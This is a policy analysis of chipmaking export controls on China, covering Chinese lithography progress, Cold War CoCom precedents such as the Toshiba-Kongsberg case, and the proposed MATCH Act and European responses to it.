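The best Chinese AI models are only some months behind the best American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in chip production. Developers can make up for scarce chips with better algorithms. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a developer has one twenty-fifth of its rival's computing power and both benefit equally from this progress. The time it needs to match a given result is then:

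- at a factor of 3 a year: ln 25 / ln 3 ≈ 2.9 years
- at a factor of 60 a year: ln 25 / ln 60 ≈ 0.8 years

Chinese developers also have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they have bought Nvidia chips and can rent capacity abroad. The controls could therefore have slowed Chinese chipmaking a great deal even if Chinese models are only slightly behind. But they have not slowed China's AI developers as much as its chip factories.

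### What would have happened without the controls?

Huawei's early output is weak evidence of what SMIC could make. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, citing SemiAnalysis, puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and a projected 805,000 in 2025. But Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by getting around American controls. Even with two dies in every accelerator, that stock could have covered both years.

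Until late 2020, TSMC also made Huawei's best phone chips, using EUV machines. American rules then ended that arrangement, and would have done so regardless of which machines SMIC could buy. This gave SMIC a large customer it might not otherwise have had, so the rules may have helped Chinese chipmaking while the tool controls held it back.

State funding complicates the comparison further. The third phase of China's main chip investment fund has $47.5 billion, some of it for lithography. Beijing would probably have spent part of this without the controls, and may have added more because of them. Smuggled parts and memory also make the controls look weaker than their text suggests.

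Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) cites three people who said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. All three are anonymous, but two are familiar with China's secret EUV project and presumably know what it lacks.

### Chinese lithography machines

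Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported in July 2026 that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun producing Chinese immersion machines. The company absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the SiCarrier subsidiary whose prototype SMIC had been testing. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The Chinese machine reportedly makes 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multiple exposures. Nobody has published its speed or overlay accuracy. The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing. Potkin quotes JP Morgan's warning that a handful of tools is very different from reliable mass production.

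The machines also depend on parts from the allies. Delays in getting parts from Japan have limited production in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the main Chinese machine uses Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML. If so, Japan and Germany could slow Chinese toolmakers by tightening controls on parts. Those controls would matter more as China tries to go from five machines to 20.

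CSIS estimates that China makes roughly 1% of its own lithography equipment. China's chip industry association puts the share at 18% of purchases in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but most of those Chinese-made machines were for older chips or for packaging, so the CSIS estimate is the better guide for advanced chips.

Beijing's 50% quota for domestic equipment, introduced in December 2025, may not quickly reduce Chinese chipmakers' reliance on ASML for lithography. A factory could meet the quota with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still buy every lithography machine from ASML. But the quota does give Chinese toolmakers assured customers, which could later help China develop its own lithography machines.

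China is much further from a usable EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The team built it with parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The optics have been the hardest part to copy.

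In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source, which it says is 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports an output of 15 watts, about 2.5% of the roughly 600 watts that ASML's production sources deliver. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. China announced a DUV machine with some fanfare a few years ago, but Ahn says in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that he has yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production.

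### Do controls speed up their own replacement?

Benson and Linafelter of CSIS argue that every blunt restriction speeds up Chinese substitution and shortens how long Western equipment is indispensable. The figures that best support this view are for other kinds of tool. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's tool purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, above Beijing's target of 30%. Their share passed 40% in etching and deposition.

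Lithography offers some support too. SMEE sold about $50 million of one DUV model in the early 2010s, then dropped it because few customers wanted it, according to the AI Futures Project. Without customers, Chinese toolmakers couldn't learn from the problems that arise in a working factory. SMIC now has a reason to help them learn because it can't buy ASML's newer machines.

ChinaTalk thinks the substitution argument is weak because China wanted its own machines long before the United States restricted them. The Chinese government supported SMEE's founding in 2002 and made domestic EUV a goal in 2015, four years before ASML's licence lapsed. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* differs in emphasis from Benson and Linafelter's article. It says Chinese efforts have not meaningfully narrowed the lithography gap, and attributes the 7 nm chips to ASML machines that China stockpiled.

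Selling machines can help Chinese competitors as well. According to Reuters, about 100 recent graduates are taking apart components from DUV and EUV machines to learn how to copy them. Controls on other tools may also slow China's development of lithography machines, since engineers need advanced etching, deposition and measuring equipment to test a new machine properly.

How much the controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking, and for how long, probably depends on the tool. Chinese firms already had usable etching and deposition machines, so restrictions on American suppliers gave them customers they could serve. In lithography, willing customers are not enough, because firms must still be able to make the machines' mirrors.

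Controls may be worthwhile even if they speed up substitution. Suppose a ban leads China to build a competitive EUV machine in 2038 instead of 2042. The ban would still keep China from using EUV until 2038, whereas with unrestricted sales it could have used ASML's machines all along. The four-year difference matters mainly to a government that would rather sell now and save the threat of a cutoff for a later crisis, but by then Chinese factories would already have many of the machines.

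### How long could the chokepoint last?

How long these chokepoints last also affects whether governments can keep track of AI chips. Barnett argues that tracking new chips would become much harder if production spread to more factories and suppliers.

The AI Futures Project has published one of the few forecasts of Chinese EUV production with an explicit method. It estimates in two ways when China will begin commercial 5 nm production with EUV. The first matches China's EUV prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV 12 to 14 years after those machines, and the same gap would put China's start between 2037 and 2039. The second takes the 23 years from the start of industrial EUV development to TSMC's 5 nm production and adds them to a Chinese start in 2015 or 2021, which gives 2038 to 2044.

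| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the EUV project, December 2025, in Reuters | – | Working chips from the prototype by 2030; the government's goal is 2028 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026, in AI Futures Project | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Large-scale use for 7 nm chips, 2032–2038 | Large-scale use for 5 nm chips, 2037–2044 |
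| UBS, September 2026, in TrendForce | High-volume production, 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Korean experts, October 2026, in Jo | – | Doubtful before 2036 |

These forecasts are closer than their dates suggest because they predict different milestones. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with its EUV machines until 2019. China could produce its first EUV chips in 2030 and still be years from making them in large numbers.

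The AI Futures Project acknowledges that relying on ASML's history has a weakness, because it is a single case and ASML had to find out what worked. Chinese engineers already know that tin droplets can produce EUV light, have former ASML staff to advise them, and can use AI systems that ASML lacked. But ASML worked with the world's best chipmakers and suppliers. Chinese firms make less than 1% of the photoresist their country needs even for the more advanced DUV machines, and have barely begun research on resists for EUV.

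The immersion forecast looks more likely than the EUV forecast to be too late. The AI Futures Project started from Yuliangsheng's prototype and did not account for Aishengna's production. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and SMIC uses them for commercial 7 nm chips, the forecast date could move several years earlier. Delivery alone would be weaker evidence, since Chinese factories have left domestic lithography machines unused before.

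## What happened when allies shared technology controls in the Cold War?

To keep advanced lithography machines from China into the 2030s, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would have to cooperate for many more years. They have coordinated export controls for that long before. From 1950 to 1994, Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The Netherlands was a founding member, and Japan joined in 1953.

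### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* that its members had ever put their agreement in writing. Members agreed to follow any decision they made unanimously, and they kept the proceedings secret. Some might have had to leave if the proceedings had been more public, because the controls were unpopular at home or conflicted with their own laws.

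Diplomats and technical specialists met in Paris to agree on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments because it covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers. Members embargoed some of these goods, allowed others up to a fixed quantity, and allowed the rest if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 118 by mid-1958, partly because European governments wanted more trade.

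A firm could still ask to sell an embargoed item as an exception. Its government put the request to the committee, where every member had to agree, so any country could block a sale by any other, though this rarely happened. In 1977 the committee considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. But American firms had also made nearly 40% of the requests, mostly because they led the world in computers. Exceptions could be harmful. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes one from the Nixon years that let an American company sell the Soviets precision grinding machines, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

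Each government licensed and policed its own exporters, and CoCom could not punish anyone. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States could cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but it never did. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted almost 40 years after that, so aid can't be the main reason its members stayed. The Office of Technology Assessment found that West German officials accepted the need for an embargo on military technology, and that CoCom's list of restricted goods gave Japan a convenient excuse for refusing awkward requests from Moscow or Beijing.

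It is hard to tell how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work and so was judging his own programme, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and illicit buying had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy itself was a bigger obstacle than CoCom, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk adopting new technology.

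### The 1982 pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s, Western European firms were supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to their countries. When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned sales of American energy equipment and technology to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign affiliates and to foreign firms with American contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The extended ban also applied to deals that European firms had already signed.

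The pipeline needed compressors to push the gas along, and European firms built them under licence from the American company General Electric. A second Congressional Research Service (1982) report that October explained that only one of the licensees, Alsthom of France, could make the rotors. The rotors were therefore a chokepoint. Washington could threaten the licence, but it could not stop a factory in France from working. The West German firm AEG-Kanis had a $265 million contract, and its parent company risked bankruptcy without it.

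European governments sided with their companies. In July Italy's foreign minister said his country would honour all signed contracts (US Embassy in Rome, *Italy and the Siberian Gas Pipeline*, 1982). In August Britain joined the governments that had told companies to ignore the ban (Nahaylo, *Russia's economic lifeline*, 1982). Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan's, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The British also resented that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union.

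Reagan lifted the sanctions before the end of the year. Allied defiance may have been one reason, but he also faced opposition at home. Asia Economy's *Russian Gas Pipeline Could Pose Danger to Europe* notes that American oil and gas companies opposed the ban and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to end it.

The allies had agreed in CoCom to withhold military technology, but not to give up a gas supply to punish the Soviet Union over Poland. The United States issued its order without their consent, so European companies received contradictory instructions from Washington and from their own governments, which backed the contracts. The ban might have worked better if it had come before the companies signed those contracts. CoCom survived the dispute, but Lind and Mastanduno report that the ban left the Soviet Union almost unaffected.

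### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1979, when a Soviet trade organisation sought machines to cut ship propellers. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to track. Milling machines can cut a propeller's complicated curves more accurately if they control movement along several axes at once, but CoCom allowed its members to sell the Soviet bloc only those that controlled two.

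Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to supply better ones. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. The table combines figures from King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) and Wicken's Norwegian study *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* ("Quiet propeller in a political storm", 1988).

| Seller and date | What it declared | What it supplied | Price |
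|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, 1981 | Two-axis milling machines | Four nine-axis machines | $17.4 million |
| Kongsberg, 1981 | Two-axis controllers | Nine-axis controllers and software | About $2 million |
| Toshiba Machine, 1983 | Drilling machines | Four five-axis milling machines | $10.7 million |

The companies said the first machines were for improving an electricity plant in Leningrad, but the machines went to a shipyard there. Customs officers in Japan and Norway checked the documents but could not properly inspect the goods, so the false descriptions were enough to get the machines through.

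Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules. Its position resembled that of a country in the two-supplier model that expects its rival to sell.

#### How the sale came to light

Hitori Kumagai, the Moscow representative of a small Japanese trading company, had helped arrange the deal. Wicken reports that after losing his job, Kumagai allegedly threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba paid him. He wrote to CoCom in December 1985, about two years after the first machines reached Leningrad. King's College London mentions another account, which could be true as well, in which the US Defense Department uncovered the sale after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

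Even with good information, Washington took about a year to get Japan to admit the violation. A CIA analyst's account, *The Toshiba Case* (1990), says that Japan denied the first American complaint in 1986. When a senior Pentagon official returned that December with more evidence, Japan rejected it, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987, after the Americans had presented the case at a CoCom meeting. Japan admitted the breach only after the American press had reported it and Congress had taken an interest.

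The analyst also describes a case that was never clearly resolved. In August 1987 the CIA found strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba's parent company had helped send microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe. Tokyo denied it. Intelligence can implicate a company without being enough to prove a violation in court, so a reluctant ally can easily ask for more proof.

Norway's investigation found other sales. Most of Kongsberg's controllers had gone to companies elsewhere in Europe, which fitted them to milling equipment and re-exported them to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. CoCom's members had missed these sales until the first scandal led Norway to investigate.

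#### Punishment and reform

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

The Japanese penalty was large compared with the contracts, but a company planning such a sale would also consider its chances of getting caught. Toshiba Machine's two contracts were worth $28.1 million. If its profit margin was the same on all its sales, and the ban cost it $100 million of them, the expected penalty exceeded the gain only if the probability of detection, p, satisfied:

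p × $100 million > $28.1 million, or p > 28%

After the affair, Japan raised the maximum export ban from one year to three. If a three-year ban cost three times as much, a 9.4% chance of detection would be enough to make the sale unprofitable on average. This estimate leaves out prison sentences, damage to the company's reputation and any American penalties.

The American penalties could have been much larger. In July 1987 Congress was considering a ban of two to five years on imports of Toshiba products, and Japan's trade minister made an emergency trip to Washington to argue against it, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions and wanted to work with allies to improve CoCom instead, but Congress passed sanctions against the firms in August 1988, more than a year after Japan had admitted the violation. Japan had already carried out its main reforms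 by then, so the threat of sanctions probably influenced those reforms, not the sanctions themselves.

Japan's export controls had legal as well as practical weaknesses. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that the trade ministry could not restrict exports on CoCom's behalf, because the law allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. The ministry kept restricting them anyway, and exporters rarely objected, according to a study by the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm. In 1987 Japan amended the law to cover international peace and security. It also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, made attempted violations a crime, and increased the ministry's export control staff from 40 to 103. About 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes.

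Japan used the same 1949 Act to restrict chipmaking tools in 2023. Without the 1987 amendment, a toolmaker might have been able to challenge those controls by citing the 1969 ruling.

The reforms had limits. In 1988 The Christian Science Monitor found that the trade ministry still decided which cases to show the foreign ministry. Norway also tightened its controls and penalties.

American pressure worked better here than in the pipeline dispute. Washington was asking Japan and Norway to enforce a rule on milling machines that they had already accepted, and their own companies had lied to their governments.

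### What was easier in the Cold War

Most CoCom members belonged to alliances meant to defend them against the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno argue that today's allies have no such common view of China, which poses no direct threat to the Netherlands or Germany.

The allies also have much more trade to lose now than they did in the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom also gave its members a regular forum to settle disagreements and change the rules for everyone at once. Without one, the United States has negotiated with one government at a time, and Chinese chipmakers have used the delays to stock up.

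Some export controls are easier to enforce now than they were in the Cold War. Companies in several countries could make advanced milling machines then, but only ASML makes EUV machines today, and it would be hard to disguise one as a different product. Ordinary parts and software are easier to disguise.

### Why CoCom ended, and whether to replace it

CoCom lost its target when the Soviet bloc collapsed. In November 1993 its members agreed to replace it with a body concerned with the spread of weapons (Lipson 1999), and they disbanded CoCom in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. It included Russia, and no member could veto another's sales.

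Proposals for a successor to CoCom became more common in 2022. That January, Cho relayed a Japanese newspaper report that the US and Japanese governments were planning a new framework covering chipmaking tools and AI (*US and Japan to Create 'Modern-Day CoCom'... Strengthening Checks on China*). After Russia invaded Ukraine, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed a permanent group of "techno-democracies", arguing that the allies' joint controls on Russia had shown governments could change their laws when they wanted to.

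Under their plan, each member would need the legal power to restrict exports to particular countries, buyers and uses. In return, the United States would exempt that member's exports from most of its extraterritorial controls. The United States has since given 33 countries a similar exemption for chipmaking tools, but without creating the forum or requiring the new powers. Wolf and Weinstein also wanted the group to deal with human rights, supply chains and China's economic ambitions. They acknowledged that few issues would be as clear as Russia's invasion.

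Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a narrower plan that would begin with chipmaking tools and six members: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan builds on the STRIDE Act, a bill that a House committee approved in April 2026. The bill would require the State Department to seek common controls with allies. Trade agreements would reward countries that joined, and the MATCH Act would put pressure on those that didn't. The article cites the Battle Act as a precedent for this pressure, though the United States never cut off aid under that act.

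Lind and Mastanduno oppose a formal successor to CoCom. They argue that it would force allies to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing, and that some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join. They also expect a wider mandate to make agreement harder. An article in China-US Focus argues that a new group is unlikely to match CoCom's membership or have controls as strict, because the allies trade so much with China.

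These objections apply less to a small, informal group that handles only chipmaking tools. CoCom was informal too, and West German officials thought in 1979 that it would probably collapse if members tried to formalise it. Secrecy would be harder to keep now, though, because Dutch MPs regularly question ministers about ASML.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is less worried about straining alliances. It argues that they have already survived major shocks and could withstand another firm American step on chipmaking tools. NATO's recovery from the pipeline dispute partly supports this view, but Washington still had to withdraw its ban. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, focuses on the costs, which fall unevenly on allied economies. He argues that the United States must offset them if it wants a shared system to last.

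## Can the United States compel an ally that disagrees?

The MATCH Act would set a deadline for talks like those the United States has held with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022. If an allied government had not adopted equivalent controls by the deadline, American officials would have to apply U.S. rules to its companies. BIS can already claim authority over most foreign chipmaking tools through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, but it chose to exempt 33 countries, and the bill would remove most of its discretion to do so.

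### From signature to American control

The timetable below comes from the original bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The dates assume, as an example, that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Days after signing | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 December 2026 | Officials begin talks with supplier countries |
| 60 | 1 March 2027 | They send Congress a list of covered tools and factories |
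| 90 | 31 March 2027 | They brief Congress on the talks, possible incentives and countries that have not aligned |
| 150 | 30 May 2027 | They certify that every supplier country has aligned, or name those that have not and extend American controls to them |
| 240 | 28 August 2027 | Latest deadline, if officials use their one extension |
| 5 years | 31 December 2031 | The act expires |

The head of BIS and the secretary of state would run the process, in coordination with the Energy and Defense departments. They would ask each supplier country to keep covered tools out of China, except for existing foreign-owned factories, and to stop supplying and servicing certain Chinese factories. Both requests would require the ally's officials to refuse licences as a matter of policy.

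An ally could instead adopt "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". Under this clause, the Dutch and Japanese governments could keep their country-neutral lists and reject applications to export to China. But American officials would have to certify the result to Congress, which would be awkward while the Dutch government refuses to publish how many applications it rejects.

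To get the extension, officials must certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to align. They must also find that the delay serves American security even though China could use the time to stockpile tools. The extension would therefore help a government with a slow parliament, but not one that objects on principle.

Once an ally aligns its rules with America's, US officials may lift the American controls on its exports. If they later decide that the ally has materially weakened those rules, they must restore the controls within 60 days. ASML would have little chance of challenging such a decision in an American court, because the bill keeps the 2018 export control law's exemption from most judicial review.

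### Which tools, how much American content, and what servicing?

The bill covers a tool or component if no "country of concern", chiefly China, makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. It also lists some tools by name, though its sponsor dropped several of them in April.

Read literally, the test applies only on the day the act becomes law. If a Chinese company began mass-producing good immersion machines in 2029, ASML's would stay on the list until the act expired, and ASML could not compete with that company for sales.

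The test could also reach well beyond immersion machines. Chinese companies don't make older, dry lithography machines in large numbers to ASML's standard either, so American officials could add those. This partly supports the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who told parliament in November that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. He overstated the risk, because there is an exception for foreign-owned factories, but the text gives officials a lot of discretion.

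The bill would cover a foreign machine if it contains any controlled American content, or a chip presumably made with American technology. The hypothetical $50 million machine with 12% American content, which falls below the usual 25% threshold, would meet both conditions.

The bill defines supplier countries instead of naming them. Any country that makes covered tools or their components qualifies, unless it is a country of concern. Germany would probably qualify because of Zeiss's optics and Trumpf's lasers.

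Servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates and troubleshooting, whether done on site or remotely. It also includes training and sharing good maintenance practice, so ASML could not teach a Chinese factory to look after its machines before leaving.

### How the House and Senate versions differ

ChinaTalk finds the House and Senate versions the same in substance but different in tone, with the Senate putting more weight on "positive incentives" and the House more willing to force the issue. That description fits the original House bill better than the version the House committee approved in April, which is less strict on servicing and gives allies up to 300 days. The Senate's deadline is still 150 days in most accounts, including *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), an article from 5 December.

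The deadline would affect how much China could buy before the controls began. ASML sold China about €8.1 billion of machines in 2025. At that rate, it would sell €3.3 billion in 150 days or €6.7 billion in 300, even without a rush of orders. Some of those machines might not be covered by the controls.

ChinaTalk also calls the controls nearly permanent because a president could not undo them without Congress, but the original House text expires after five years. Based on the UBS forecast, China could already be making its own immersion machines in high volume by the end of 2031.

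### Why factories depend on servicing

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories. According to ChinaTalk, these engineers do preventive maintenance, recalibrate the tools and replace parts, because gases run out and components break. A factory loses money whenever a tool is idle.

A lithography machine can also keep running but produce scrap if its overlay (the alignment of successive patterns on the wafer) has drifted. Chinese chipmakers are especially vulnerable to this because they make their best chips with repeated exposures.

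### What would happen if the engineers left?

ChinaTalk, which spoke to people in government and the chip industry, reports that some experts expect the tools in China's advanced factories to stop working within a year, but it doubts this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, often through subcontractors. If the foreign companies withdrew, Chinese factories could hire the same people at higher salaries, though some specialised work needs staff from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

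The disagreement is largely about how many faults the remaining engineers could fix. Suppose 5% of a factory's machines break down each month. If nobody can repair them, the share still running after a year is:

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

If local engineers can repair three out of four, the factory loses only 1.25% a month:

0.9875¹² ≈ 86%

These rates are invented, and a real factory would also strip broken machines for parts. But even the pessimistic case leaves half the machines running, so the one-year prediction holds only if machines fail much faster or if they all soon use up the same part.

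The light source may be such a part. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether these companies could still deliver lasers once ASML's engineers had gone. The original text seems clearer. It would forbid exporting to the listed factories any item that American rules can cover, and a laser with a single chip in it probably qualifies. However, ChinaTalk expects Washington to do only the minimum to enforce this. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply some replacements, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry.

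Limits on servicing have already been partly tested. American toolmakers have been unable to service China's advanced factories freely since October 2022, yet SMIC has kept expanding. But those factories could gradually replace American etching and deposition tools with Chinese ones, which they can't yet do with ASML's lithography machines. According to ChinaTalk, losing those machines could end Chinese advanced chipmaking for some years.

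A slow decline in output and yield therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop, with lithography affected most. The decline would also be hard to reverse, because the bill would bar Chinese factories from buying replacements for worn-out machines.

### Where the bill stood on 8 December 2026

The bill's supporters want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Only a committee had approved the Senate's version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

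On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and its two companion bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good way to pass a measure that might otherwise stall.

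Even so, IO+ reported on 8 December that the MATCH Act might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Congress had not yet voted on the combined defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed only the House version, so the deadline and the servicing rules were still unsettled. The House version also contains a disputed measure on voter eligibility, which could delay the rest of the bill.

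The White House had not publicly backed the MATCH Act. 葉 cites a senior European official as saying that when the EU complained, the White House replied only that Congress was acting on its own initiative.

### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Netherlands has fought the bill while joining other American chip projects. Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026) reports that on 23 June Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, and lobbied against the bill on the same trip to Washington. It was the Dutch cabinet's second visit over the bill in a short time. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes Sjoerdsma as mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart.

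By mid-November the Dutch government had formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told MPs that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He did not think the bill was certain to pass, but the cabinet was preparing for it (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

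Ma, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Sjoerdsma was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures. Asking for non-enforcement makes some sense, since the White House has shown little enthusiasm for the bill.

When EU trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended Europe's controls as "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The second claim is hard to accept if Chinese lithography machines contain Zeiss lenses, as the Financial Times has reported. His argument that allies should agree on controls through consultation is more convincing. The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in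 fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) sums up that position as "agreed not imposed".

Dutch MPs then wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (3 December 2026). Two days later, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would also appeal directly to Congress. Sjoerdsma arranged another trip to Washington at short notice, with talks planned for 9 and 10 December. His spokeswoman said he would approach everyone who was influential or affected by the bill, according to trend's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026).

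### What could the EU do?

Two EU laws are the obvious candidates for countermeasures. The blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for damages those laws cause. The Commission would first have to add the MATCH Act to the annex, as it did with American sanctions on Iran in 2018.

ASML could then be breaking European law by obeying American law. But the statute can't make a company sell anything, and it allows the Commission to exempt a company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying the American law. ASML would have a strong case because it needs American parts. Many large European companies left Iran after 2018 despite the statute, since they had more to lose in the United States.

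The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act closely fits that description, although American officials would presumably reply that a security control is not coercion. The EU could respond with tariffs, export restrictions, limits on American services or the exclusion of American companies from public contracts.

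The EU's process for responding to coercion would be slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have about eight weeks to decide whether it amounts to coercion. After those roughly 180 days, the EU must still try to negotiate. Under a 150-day deadline, American controls could come first unless the Commission started as soon as the bill passed.

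Member governments decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Dutch therefore need support from large countries such as Germany and France. Governments that depend on American protection against Russia may not want a trade fight over ASML's sales to China.

### The case for compelling allies

Supporters of the bill can point out that since 2022 the allies have been slow to follow the American controls and still have not banned the servicing of advanced Chinese factories, and that Chinese chipmakers used each delay to stock up. In ChinaTalk's view, opponents of the bill have to explain where they would draw the line, given that years of talks have achieved so little.

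The delay has also been unfair to American companies, which gave up work that their rivals still do in the same factories. This affects security too, because support for the control at home may not last if American companies lose business and China gets its machines serviced anyway.

A mandatory deadline would make BIS's threat to remove the Netherlands from its list of exempt countries more believable. Dutch officials know that a president may prefer a trade deal or a quiet summit to carrying out the threat, but the bill would require US officials to act. ChinaTalk adds that this could also help the president with Beijing, because he could blame Congress for controls he had no power to lift. It quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing another China law as useful in this way.

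Supporters also think the quarrel would be manageable. Unlike in the 1982 pipeline dispute, the allies have had years of warning, and they stand to lose sales rather than an energy supply. ChinaTalk argues that the Dutch and Japanese have already accepted in principle that American rules can apply abroad, since they let Washington use them to stop smuggling through other countries. This is the weakest part of the case, because a government can welcome American help in stopping smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore and still object when the same rule overrides its own decisions.

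### The case against

Opponents of the MATCH Act object to who would decide on restrictions as much as to the restrictions themselves. Dutch ministers, who answer to parliament, have repeatedly restricted ASML. Under the Act, American officials would judge whether those ministers had done enough and, if not, restrict access to American technology. In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, CSIS contrasts the bill's mandate with the discreet cooperation the allies have managed so far. CSIS suggests that the bill's worst flaw may be that it glosses over whether foreign governments are willing or able to change their rules.

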